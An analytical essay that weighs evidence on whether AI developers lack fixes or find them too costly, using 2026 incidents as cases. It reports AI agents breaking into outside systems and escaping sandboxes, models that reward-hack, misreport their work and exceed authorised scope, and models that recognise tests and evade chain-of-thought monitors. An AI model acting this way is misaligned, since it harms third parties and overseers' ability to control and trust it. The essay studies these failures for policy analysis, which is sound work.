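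He is surely right that users would leave if a chatbot said "I don't know" often enough, and a company has to guess how often that is. The homework chatbot could seem honest if it declined 5 per cent of questions, but if it declined half, pupils might switch to a rival that always has an answer. The rival's answers might be wrong, but pupils who need to ask probably wouldn't notice.

Since then, part of what developers lose when their models admit ignorance has started to shrink, because of changes in testing that have little to do with users. In November 2025 Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, introduced AA-Omniscience, a test that deducts as much for a wrong answer as it awards for a right one and nothing for declining. It later made the test part of its overall ranking, so a developer can now score higher there if its model admits ignorance. Better scoring can't remove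 every confident error, because a model can only abstain from a mistake if it has some sign that it is about to make one. GPT-5 thinking mini declined to answer more than half of the SimpleQA questions and still got 26 per cent of the full set wrong.

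## Misbehaving agents: what paused training and a shelved model show

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform AI developers use, while trying to complete a hard test of hacking skills that OpenAI had given them. Nobody had jailbroken the agents or planted an instruction for them to find. More than 1,000 agents were involved, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*.

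A developer can respond to this kind of failure by training models not to attempt unauthorised actions, or by making sure that such attempts fail. In the months after the break-in, OpenAI and Anthropic both interrupted valuable work, and OpenAI held back a model it had planned to sell. The companies made these decisions themselves, whereas a government imposed the suspension of Fable 5. The decisions may therefore be evidence of which fixes the companies knew.

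### The argument from accepted losses

Suppose the homework chatbot starts emailing pupils' teachers without permission. If the company leaves the fault in place, outsiders learn little, because the fault may cost it almost nothing. They learn much more if the company switches the chatbot off and gives up $80 million in sales, because a company that knew and trusted a $20 million fix would have paid for it and kept selling.

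This evidence is much stronger. In the earlier illustration, the cheapest known fix is equally likely to cost anything up to $100 million, so the chance that it would cost more than $80 million is one in five, and the Bayes factor in favour of "not known" is 5. The factor was only 1.1 when the company tolerated a failure that cost it $10 million. Outsiders can also use a sacrifice to estimate roughly how much the company wants the failure gone, which they otherwise have to guess.

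But the company might already have a working fix that takes two weeks to install. It would then switch the chatbot off for two weeks, just as it would if its engineers were still looking for a fix. Outsiders can often tell the two cases apart afterwards by looking at what the company changed before it switched the chatbot back on.

### Two pauses at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes the first response. Immediately after the break-in, the company stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then resumed the work piece by piece. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and put its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI says that meeting its new security standards caused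 "great cost and delays".

The large run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). By then OpenAI had isolated model-written code more strongly, cut riskier work off from the internet, and extended monitoring to all training and testing in which its more capable models use tools. These are mostly familiar security measures, so OpenAI seems to have spent the August pause more on installing fixes than on discovering them.

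OpenAI believes, based on tests it ran afterwards, that the safeguards on its commercial products at the time would have prevented the break-in. OpenAI has a commercial interest in saying this, but if the claim is true, the company already had a fix that it hadn't applied to its own research.

The second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when a research model that was supposed to train offline got through a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring software alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about another two and a half hours, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Under the August rules, staff were expected to stop the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was a false alarm. Either this alert had a lower priority or people responded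 too slowly.

OpenAI then stopped training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, teams of agents tried to break out of the research environment and found several ways to do it, which OpenAI says it fixed. It also cut training off from the live internet, so agents now practise on stored web pages. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the company considers the live internet unnecessary for training and "most evaluation".

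Disconnecting a computer from the internet is an old technique, and OpenAI could have started building its collection of stored pages before July. The connection was open even though people already knew how to keep agents out of other people's computers.

OpenAI appears not to know how to reliably train a model not to attempt a break-in. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, says the company depends heavily on security during research because it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". The monitoring it introduced in August uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing as running the monitored models does. Installation time can explain a two-week pause, but it can't explain this continuing cost. A careful company would keep some monitoring even around a model it trusted, but OpenAI would presumably spend less if it knew how to train models that reliably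 stayed within their limits. The continuing cost is therefore better evidence than either pause that it lacks this knowledge.

OpenAI has explicitly said something similar, that the industry hasn't solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (Engadget, *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*).

### Anthropic's faulty exercises

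Anthropic reported on 30 July that Claude models had gained access to real computer systems in three incidents, after a mistake left the internet open in another organisation's test environment. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), dated 31 August, the company then paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models. It also paused, for several weeks, its riskier reinforcement learning environments, the exercises on which models practise and earn rewards. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary on LessWrong, calls the first pause relatively minor and the second plausibly a lot more expensive.

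By the end of August, the hacking tests were running again and so was most of the reinforcement learning, with a new classifier monitoring for misbehaviour. Some exercises were still on hold until a person could review them or a better classifier was available.

Several of the safeguards Anthropic added cost almost nothing, so expense can't explain why they were missing. For example, it now expects testers to check that an environment is sealed before each evaluation, and to tell the model in the prompt which systems are off limits. Anthropic says it had largely been relying on one layer of defence where it needed several, which sounds like the slackness of the tugboat owners.

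The company suspects that the behaviour comes partly from exercises with faulty scoring, which teach a model to cheat by earning the reward without doing the task. Researchers call this reward hacking. To test the idea, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real exercises on which models had cheated or could cheat. In simulations, the resulting model tried to break out of its environment and attack other systems, and to satisfy a grader, it gave advice on making bioweapons. The same model before this training behaved much less badly, as did several of Anthropic's public models.

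The experiment trained a model only on faulty exercises, which is far worse than ordinary training, and used another language model to simulate the systems under attack. Still, it supports a simple remedy, which is to remove or repair the exercises that reward cheating.

Anthropic has sometimes managed this quickly. In February it noticed an unreleased model addressing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that had no reviewer. It threw away three days of training, changed the exercises and resumed from an earlier copy. In November 2025 it had reported another fix that took few resources. Changing the prompt used in training could limit the spread of reward hacking into other misbehaviour.

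The exercises as a whole were harder to fix. By spring, Anthropic was producing new ones faster than it could check them. In April it froze all changes for about a month and found problems in more than 10 per cent of the exercises it was using. It repaired these before reinstating them, but some faulty exercises still got through.

Part of this is due to ignorance, since Anthropic's tools cannot detect every fault. Part is due to carelessness, since human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. Some of it also reflects a tradeoff, since Anthropic could have produced fewer exercises and checked each one properly, but its models would then have improved more slowly.

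### The model that OpenAI shelved

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and Codex in October, but dropped the plan in late September because the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to go beyond its instructions. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

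The shelved model is better evidence than the pauses that the fix is unknown. OpenAI could contain a research model by disconnecting it, but customers buy an agent so that it can use their files and accounts. The developer therefore has to rely largely on training to keep a model on sale within its limits.

Jain also said that "there's a trade-off" in anything to do with safety and alignment. The new model was better at finishing difficult tasks, but Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI struggled to combine this persistence with restraint. Suppose a user asks an agent to finish a report, but one of the files is locked. A lazy agent gives up, while an overly persistent one finds a colleague's password and opens the file. The user wants an agent that looks for another source and asks the user if there isn't one.

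OpenAI could probably have trained GPT-6.1 Astra to give up sooner, but that might have left it no more useful than the model already on sale. The decision not to release it suggests that in September OpenAI knew of no fix that would have kept enough of the improvement to make the model worth selling.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The company had said it would keep the same base model, look for the cause of the problems and reward the right behaviour in further training. According to OpenAI's safety documentation, quoted in the commentator Zvi's review *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model scored about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. Inaccurate reporting was one of the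 faults that had stopped the release of GPT-6.1, so OpenAI seems to have fixed it only in part, or to have accepted what remained.

### Other reasons to stop

OpenAI explains the pauses and the shelved model by saying that it sometimes needs "more time to meet our safety standards". This fits the August pause well. For GPT-6.1 Astra, the explanation is compatible with OpenAI not knowing a fix, since a company that will need seven weeks to work one out doesn't know it yet. But a problem that takes seven weeks to solve isn't a very deep one, which limits what we can conclude from this case.

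The loss may also have been smaller than it looked. GPT-6 Astra was already available, and OpenAI released the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol at its developer conference around the same time, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi*. OpenAI gave up only the revenue that GPT-6.1 Astra would have added to sales of its other models over a couple of months. If that added revenue had been $10 million rather than $80 million, the Bayes factor in the earlier example would drop from 5 to 1.1.

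Fear of regulators and concern for reputation need different treatment. OpenAI had several reasons to worry by late September. Its agents had got into Australia's public health insurance system and targeted American government websites, and Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop the company from training new models without independent oversight. OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing for expected stock market listings, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

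These pressures explain why OpenAI wanted the failure gone, but not why it would choose an expensive way of avoiding it over a cheap one. A company that fears a court has good reason to use a cheap fix if it has one, unless the sacrifice itself impresses people. An official can see a cancelled launch much more easily than an improvement in training. When OpenAI slowed work on GPT-6 Astra in August, it told the White House about the delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). That may have been ordinary courtesy, but a company could also make a show of stopping while it had an adequate fix.

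### Whether a fix has worked

A fix counts as known only if there is good evidence that it works. Attackers provide some of that evidence for a jailbreak filter when they try to get past it. It is harder to show that an agent will respect its limits when nobody is testing it.

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built "honeypot" tests, which give a model an extremely hard task and a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. The UK AI Security Institute simulated supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker slips malicious code into software that other people rely on. Both organizations tested the same two models without their usual safeguards.

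| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: tried to attack surrounding systems | 56% | 0% |
| UK institute: completed an unauthorised attack | 6.3% | 29.2% |

The newer model no longer misbehaved on OpenAI's test, but on the institute's test it misbehaved more than four times as often as the older model. In some runs it kept misbehaving after the institute had told it that anything not listed was out of bounds. It sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope and then took it anyway, on the grounds that the action was harmless or not expressly forbidden.

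OpenAI may have fixed behaviour similar to the July incident without fixing the general tendency. The model may also have behaved well in the honeypots because it recognised them as tests. The institute acknowledges that recognising a test may have made behaviour worse in its own results, since a model that knows an attack is simulated might see no harm in it.

A hypothetical example shows how much this matters. If a model never misbehaves in 300 independent tests, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that it misbehaves less than about 1 per cent of the time. But if the model recognises 270 of them as tests and always behaves in those, only the other 30, which the developer usually can't identify, are evidence of how it acts unobserved, and the limit rises to about 10 per cent.

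This problem may be getting worse. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Zvi expects such monitoring to soon have little value where it matters most. OpenAI still relies on it, alongside checks on what the model does.

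Containment is easier to check, though still not easy. Redwood Research and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found a flaw in OpenAI's internal system that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but neither had verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

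Riley reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* that OpenAI has since trained a version of GPT-6 Astra to attack only the targets a researcher has authorised, and built another safety test based on the July break-in. Such training may work, but it is a proposed fix rather than a known one until somebody shows that it works outside tests.

The argument from accepted losses is weaker in one respect, because a developer might already have a training method that works and still hold back a model because it can't confirm that the method works. Holding the model back therefore shows only that the developer has no fix it trusts. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI says that developers should have to document the safety of each advanced training run before continuing it. But it doubts that these documents can yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, partly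 because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour.

### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic once promised to pause training powerful models, and accept a large loss, if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. The promise was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary safety rules, until the company removed it in February 2026. According to Axios, the company argued that one developer's pause could leave the world less safe if less careful developers carried on.

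The argument is about competition and doesn't depend on whether anyone knows how to make the models safe. A company can always avoid the dangers of its own next model by pausing. Anthropic objected that it would bear the whole burden of a pause while the public might get little protection. It had always kept the right to revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop important commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones.

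The new policy sets public goals for security and alignment, and requires regular reports on risk. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research group, notes that the goals are "no hard commitments", although Anthropic says that missing them would reflect poorly on it. A critic could object that a promise to pause is most useful when it is hard to keep. Every developer can also cite its rivals as a reason not to pause, and if they all do, none of them will.

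The summer's events partly support the critic. Anthropic paused part of its training though no pledge required it to, and OpenAI stopped twice and still had a new flagship model on sale by November. OpenAI said the model beat Anthropic's best Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost. Both companies could evidently withstand short pauses. But these lasted days or weeks, whereas the old pledge could have required Anthropic to stop for as long as it took to develop adequate safeguards.

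While Anthropic's pledge stood, anyone who trusted it could take continued training as a sign that the company considered its safeguards adequate. Now that Anthropic has dropped the pledge, it might continue training even if it considers them inadequate, because it thinks stopping unilaterally would do no good.

Anthropic said in August that it wants the whole industry to adopt a lawful, verifiable way to slow down together. But if a company had to pause because everyone else did, we could learn much less about which fixes it knew than from a voluntary pause.

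## Evidence that separates an unknown fix from an expensive one

An outsider who looks once at an unfixed failure can't tell whether the developer lacks a fix or has decided not to pay for one. She can learn more by watching what happens when the failure gets more expensive or a fix gets cheaper, and by comparing products, customers and rival companies. Six tests of this kind are useful, though each sometimes gives the wrong answer.

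### The failure gets more expensive

Suppose the poisonous gas recipes cost the homework company $5 million a year in complaints, and a new law then fines it $50 million a year for them. If the company already knows a fix, and the fix's cost of $20 million a year was the only obstacle, the fix should appear within weeks. If no fix is known, the company can only patch the prompts that inspectors have found, switch off part of the product, or start doing research.

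The ban on Fable 5 was a test of this kind, and it produced a narrow patch in under three weeks. A messier test began in January 2026 with Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into his social network X. For some weeks, X users had been asking Grok to undress people in photographs, including children. According to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026), users made and spread at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images this way.

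On 9 January the company limited image generation and editing to paying subscribers (Fortune, 2026). The idea was that paying users are easier to identify, but a deepfakes expert told Fortune that abusers could give false details and use temporary payment methods. Ofcom (2026), Britain's online safety regulator, opened a formal investigation on 12 January. By 15 January, X had announced that the Grok account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. According to DW, X also blocked users from generating such pictures in places where they are illegal.

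Within a week of its first restriction, the company had found a much stricter one, but the restrictions only partly worked. Grok's public account stopped producing "the same flood" of sexualised pictures, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, but the chatbot went on making them. Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes nine reporters' tests of the chatbot after the announcement. Malwarebytes reports that in these tests Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of the first 55 prompts. In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporter had said that the person in the picture was vulnerable or would be humiliated. Five days later, Grok produced them for 29 of 43 prompts. The fall from 82 to 67 per cent could be due to chance.

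Someone who applied the test to the chatbot alone would have got the wrong answer. There had been a worldwide scandal and an official investigation, and the failure was still there weeks later, so apparently nobody knew how to fix it. But the reporters gave identical prompts to chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Meta, and those refused. A fix was known, at least for users who state outright that the person in the photograph has not consented. (The refusals don't show that anyone could stop a user who lies about consent.)

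Several things could explain why Grok's developer did not use the fix everywhere. The scandal was about pictures that appeared in public, so the company may have had far more reason to block those than pictures made in private. It may also have had too few staff to move quickly. Vergnolle cites press reports of internal documents that put Grok's safety team at two or three people for most of 2025. In her opinion, which rests partly on allegations in lawsuits, Grok's guardrails "were removed, or never built" for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. None of these explanations assumes that the company didn't know how to make a chatbot refuse.

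Further restrictions came only in the autumn. On 14 October, CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content* reported that the company, by then called SpaceXAI, had stopped British users of the separate Grok service from viewing, generating or sharing pornography. Ofcom had finished gathering evidence on X but had not decided whether X broke the law. An EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect at the start of December and will raise the cost of the failure again.

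How quickly a fix arrives means little unless we know what it covers. A fix made within a week may cover only the cases reported in the press. A problem may also go unfixed for nine months because nobody has installed a fix that already exists.

### A crude substitute

A company that can afford a precise fix will normally choose it over a blunt one that annoys everyone. If the company chooses the blunt fix and loses a lot by doing so, it probably didn't have a precise one. If a precise fix existed but cost too much, the company would more likely have left the failure alone.

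In February 2023, Microsoft was testing a chatbot in its search engine, Bing, and found that it could wander off the subject or become rude in long conversations. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* announced a limit of five turns per conversation and 50 per day for each user, where a turn is one question and one reply. It explained that very long chats could confuse the underlying model, and added that only about 1 per cent of conversations had 50 or more messages. Five turns make ten messages, so Microsoft was cutting conversations off at a fifth of that length. Microsoft probably couldn't tell which conversations were about to go wrong, or it would have limited only those.

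Users complained, and after five days the company raised the limits to six turns per session and 60 a day. The Bing team wrote in Microsoft's *The new Bing and Edge* that its internal testing would not typically have found such long and intricate sessions. So the failure had persisted before the public trial because hardly anyone had seen it.

Better measures followed within weeks. gHacks' *Microsoft increases Bing Chat turns to 200/20 per day* reported that the model had sometimes been unable to tell its own answers from search results and users' questions. Microsoft added tags to track who had said what, and raised the limit in stages to 20 turns. Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* reported that by 1 June the limit was 30 turns a conversation and 300 a day. It seems right to infer from the crude cap that Microsoft apparently had no precise fix in February, but it would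 have been a mistake to infer that the problem was deep.

The cap also stayed in place after the emergency ended. A 2024 table in Microsoft's *Features in Copilot* lists 30 turns per chat for people without a subscription to its office assistant and unlimited turns for subscribers. By then Microsoft had a commercial reason to keep a limit, so the cap probably wasn't a sign that long chats still confused the model.

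Google's crude substitute has lasted much longer. A few weeks after Google released its Photos app in May 2015, the software developer Jacky Alciné discovered that the app had labelled photographs of Black people as gorillas. A Google engineer answered his complaint within 90 minutes. The New York Times (2015) reported that the company was "temporarily" removing the gorilla label and the ability to search for gorillas. In a later WIRED article kept by the AI Incident Database, a spokesperson confirmed that Google was still blocking "gorilla", along with "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey".

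Eight years after the original mistake, journalists tested Google Photos again for The New York Times' *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* (2023). In a set of 44 images, the app found the cats and kangaroos but none of the primates, according to PetaPixel's *Google’s Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* (2023).

Computer vision improved enormously during the eight years in which Google seemed unable to teach a computer the difference between a person and a gorilla. A copy of the article on ttef.in reports two former employees' simple diagnosis, that Google had trained the software on too few photographs of Black people. More photographs would presumably have made the error much rarer, but perhaps not rare enough. If the software processed a billion photographs of people a week and made this mistake once in a billion, it would be extremely accurate,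 but Google would still have a new scandal about once a week.

However, hardly anyone needs to search their photos for gorillas, so Google loses almost nothing by blocking the search. The block is therefore weak evidence about what other fixes Google knew how to make. Bing's cap on conversation length was better evidence because users wanted long conversations and resented losing them. Apple's photo search has the same gap as Google's, but this adds little evidence because Apple could see what had happened to Google and had the same reason to be careful.

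### Uneven protection

If nobody knows how to prevent a failure, it should be about equally common wherever the technology is used. If a fix exists but is expensive, protection should be strongest where the failure would hurt the developer most or where the fix would annoy the fewest customers.

The UK AI Security Institute measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies reported that one model took about five hours to break on requests about biological misuse and about ten minutes on other harmful requests. When his team attacked the latest models from different developers, some took about half an hour and others about five hours. The Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, describes the same pattern and says the differences between systems usually come from how much effort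 a company has put into its defences and which products it chooses to give the best ones.

The gap between risk areas partly reflects how much blocking misuse would disrupt legitimate use. The institute points out that there may be less disruption when the misuse has few harmless counterparts. A filter against modifying viruses hinders some virologists, but a filter against everything that might help a fraudster would hinder anyone who writes a sales letter. Part of the gap could also be technical, because a narrow subject may be easier for a classifier to recognise. The comparison doesn't show how much each explanation contributes.

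Comparing developers on the same subject is more informative because the science and the harmless users are much the same for both. The developer whose model's safeguards failed in half an hour could evidently have had better ones. It may not have known how to build them if its rival kept the method secret, but Anthropic, for one, has published a great deal about its classifiers. So weak protection against biological misuse often reflects how much a company chose to spend.

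None of this shows that a complete fix is known. The institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, including those with the most expensive defences, and the answers it extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. By late 2025, developers knew how to make jailbreaking take an expert hours, but apparently none knew how to prevent it.

A company can give selected customers more protection than everyone else or less, and the two cases are evidence of different things. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode gives cautious organisations more, which shows that there is a known fix most users go without. GPT-6 Astra is an example of less. In September 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI would limit the model's strongest hacking abilities to a small group of testers. Shutting out the public is a known and costly fix, since other customers might have paid for those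 abilities. But if OpenAI could reliably tell a defender's request from an attacker's by reading it, it would have much less need to check who was asking. The restriction is therefore some evidence that OpenAI has no filter precise enough to do this.

### A method gets cheaper

Once developers have adopted a fix, its history can also show whether cost had delayed it. If so, there should be records of an earlier version that worked but was too expensive to use, and adoption should have followed a fall in price. If developers hadn't known how to fix the problem, they should have adopted the fix soon after the first version that worked at all.

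Anthropic's classifiers fit the first pattern because the prototype worked well but refused too many ordinary requests to be usable. The AI Security Institute attributes the improvement in biological safeguards partly to this kind of monitoring, along with better training and faster repair of known jailbreaks.

When a company adopts a fix that has become cheaper, it is hard to be sure that the lower price was the reason. Suppose a filter costs the homework company $30 million a year while the failure costs it $10 million. Engineers then get the filter down to $8 million, and the company installs it. If a new law had meanwhile raised the cost of the failure to $40 million, the company would have bought the filter even at $30 million. Similarly, OpenAI's text watermarking method had improved by the time OpenAI announced watermarks for European users, but the company acted because the law required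 it.

Methods also tend to become more reliable as they become cheaper, so a developer that held back may have been waiting for evidence that the filter worked outside the laboratory as well as for a lower price. If several developers with different customers and legal duties all adopt the filter soon after its price falls, the price is probably the reason.

### Years of research

When capable people work hard on a problem for years without progress, the most likely explanation is that nobody knows how to solve it. If a fix exists but costs too much, researchers will probably start from the version that works, try to make it cheaper, and report the same protection at a lower cost.

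Research on jailbreaks shows signs of both an unknown fix and an expensive one. Davies's team had been attacking models for two years, with the cooperation of most leading developers, and had broken every one. Whenever the defenders improved, the attackers found more sophisticated methods, and Davies concluded that "we're a long way from cracking it". But the defenders had made progress. Breaking one leading model took ten minutes of expert work, and breaking another released six months later took more than seven hours.

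Davies attributes the improvement mainly to targeted spending by companies. More capable models are not much harder to break. In a public competition that the institute ran with the security company Gray Swan, differences in capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted attack. So a developer can make its models much more resistant by spending more, and weak protection on some subjects reflects its budget more than the limits of knowledge. Still, two years of spending by some of the world's richest companies had not produced a model that the institute couldn't break.

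Evidence that a fix is unknown, rather than too expensive, is stronger when the researchers have no product to protect. The institute has seen less progress in defending open-weight models "even in exploratory academic work". A professor loses no customers if her experimental model refuses every chemistry question, so commercial cost can't explain why she hasn't found a defence that still works after an attacker alters the weights. Filtering training data is a partial exception, though the institute considers it unclear how well this will work in practice.

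Outsiders can easily overestimate how much effort has gone into a problem. Vergnolle compares Grok's reported safety team of two or three people with its estimated 83.5 million monthly users in the last quarter of 2025. If a team that small doesn't solve a problem, that is little evidence that the problem can't be solved.

Companies may also have told their researchers to look only for cheap fixes, much as Anthropic capped false refusals before it chose its classifiers' thresholds. If such a search fails, it shows only that the researchers found no cheap fix, and someone may still know an expensive one. Because attackers improve too, recording only "broken" every year can hide considerable progress by the defenders.

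### What developers say

A developer knows more than anyone else about the fixes it has tried, but it has reasons to distort what it reports. It may say that compliance is impossible or ruinously expensive if it fears a new rule, or that the problem is under control if it is selling to hospitals.

How specifically a developer describes a fix can help show whether the fix is unknown or just expensive. A developer that knows of a fix with drawbacks can describe both, as OpenAI did for Lockdown Mode, while one that knows of no fix can only promise to look for one. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed twelve AI companies' published safety policies against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They found that the companies tend to commit to "developing" mitigations without specifying them in advance.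 For the risk of losing control of an AI system, most companies described open research questions.

A vague promise such as "we will develop appropriate safeguards" looks like an admission of ignorance, and for loss of control it probably is one. Vague promises are also convenient for a company that knows of an expensive fix and doesn't want to pay for it. Stelling and colleagues note that a Californian law allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer breaks its own published policy, though it is unclear what would count as a breach. Whatever a company's engineers know, its lawyers would therefore have a reason to avoid naming a specific safeguard and a date.

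Stelling and colleagues also suggest checking claims of impossibility by seeing whether a competitor has already done the thing. They imagined a company that adopted the best practice found anywhere among the twelve. It would score 54 per cent, compared with a median of 18 per cent. On governance, meaning who makes decisions and who checks them, it would score 75 per cent against a median of 20, and on risk analysis 39 per cent against 17.

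The comparison suggests that ignorance is a better explanation for weak risk analysis than for weak governance. Some techniques for analysing the risks of advanced AI may not exist yet. But other industries have long known how to appoint a risk officer or commission an internal audit, so a company that has done neither can hardly claim not to know how. However, the scores are based on what companies have written down, and a company can behave better or worse than its policy.

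Claims about cost can be checked against what earlier rules turned out to cost. In *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000) compared predicted and actual costs for 25 rules, mostly American, on the environment and safety at work. Predicted total costs were too high for 12 rules and too low for 6. Some of the overestimates arose because firms found cheaper ways to comply that nobody had foreseen. Others were less encouraging, because the rule cost less as a result of cutting emissions by less than expected.

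Regulators made most of these predictions, and they have less reason to exaggerate than the firms they regulate, so the study doesn't measure how far to discount a company's own complaints. Frequent overestimation also doesn't prove bias. Suppose nine rules out of ten cost $50 million each and the tenth goes badly wrong and costs $550 million, for an average of $100 million. An honest official who predicts $100 million for each rule will be too high nine times in ten but right on average.

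Later work has looked at why predictions miss. *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) reviewed studies of 13 major rules from the US Environmental Protection Agency, and most of the studies examined how firms had actually complied. Developers' forecasts have the same weak point, because a developer that says a safeguard would ruin its product is usually estimating the cost of the version it can build today. The fall in the cost of Anthropic's classifiers suggests that a sincere claim of ruinous cost can go out of date within a year.

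### Combining the results

| Test | If no fix is known | If a known fix costs too much | How the result can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The failure gets more expensive | Patches, withdrawal or new research | A broad fix appears quickly | A quick fix may be narrow; a slow one may reflect a slow company |
| A crude substitute | The company accepts a blunt and costly restriction | The failure stays, or a precise fix arrives under pressure | The substitute may cost nothing, or outlast its purpose |
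| Uneven protection | Protection is poor everywhere | Protection is best where it pays | Some subjects are easier to defend; rivals may have secrets |
| A method gets cheaper | Adoption follows the first version that works | Adoption follows a fall in price | The law or the method's reliability may have changed too |
| Years of research | Many approaches fail | Work concentrates on cutting the cost | The effort may be small, or limited to cheap fixes |
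| The developer's statements | It promises research | It names a fix and its drawbacks | It may exaggerate difficulty or ease |

Suppose an observer gives even odds that the company knows how to stop its homework chatbot from giving out gas recipes. The company then starts paying heavy fines for the recipes, but six months later the chatbot still gives them out. She thinks this would happen at 90 in 100 companies that know of no fix and at 30 in 100 that know one. The Bayes factor in favour of "not known" is therefore 3, which raises her probability that the company knows of no fix from 50 to 75 per cent.

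The company then blocks all questions about chemistry and loses a tenth of its pupils. She thinks 80 in 100 companies with no known fix would do this, compared with 20 in 100 companies with a known fix, which gives a factor of 4. Multiplying the factors gives odds of 12 to 1 that there is no known fix, or a probability of about 92 per cent.

The multiplication is correct only if, among companies of each kind, the first result doesn't make the second more likely. That may well be false. A company that knows a precise filter but has nobody free to install it will go on paying fines for six months, then choose the blunt block because any new employee can set it up in an afternoon. The counts below show the difference this makes.

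| | Companies with no known fix | Companies with a known fix |
|---|---|---|
| Failure remains after six months of fines | 90 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Company blocks all chemistry | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Both, if the results are independent | 72 of 100 | 6 of 100 |
| Both, if understaffing links them in companies with a known fix | 72 of 100 | 20 of 100 |

In the last row, all 20 companies that know a fix and block chemistry anyway are among the 30 that were slow to respond to the fines. The combined factor is then 72 divided by 20, or 3.6, and the probability that no fix is known is 78 per cent. The chemistry block has raised that probability by only three points from 75 per cent, although it had seemed to raise it to 92. The observer should find out how many people the company employs to install its safeguards before multiplying the factors.
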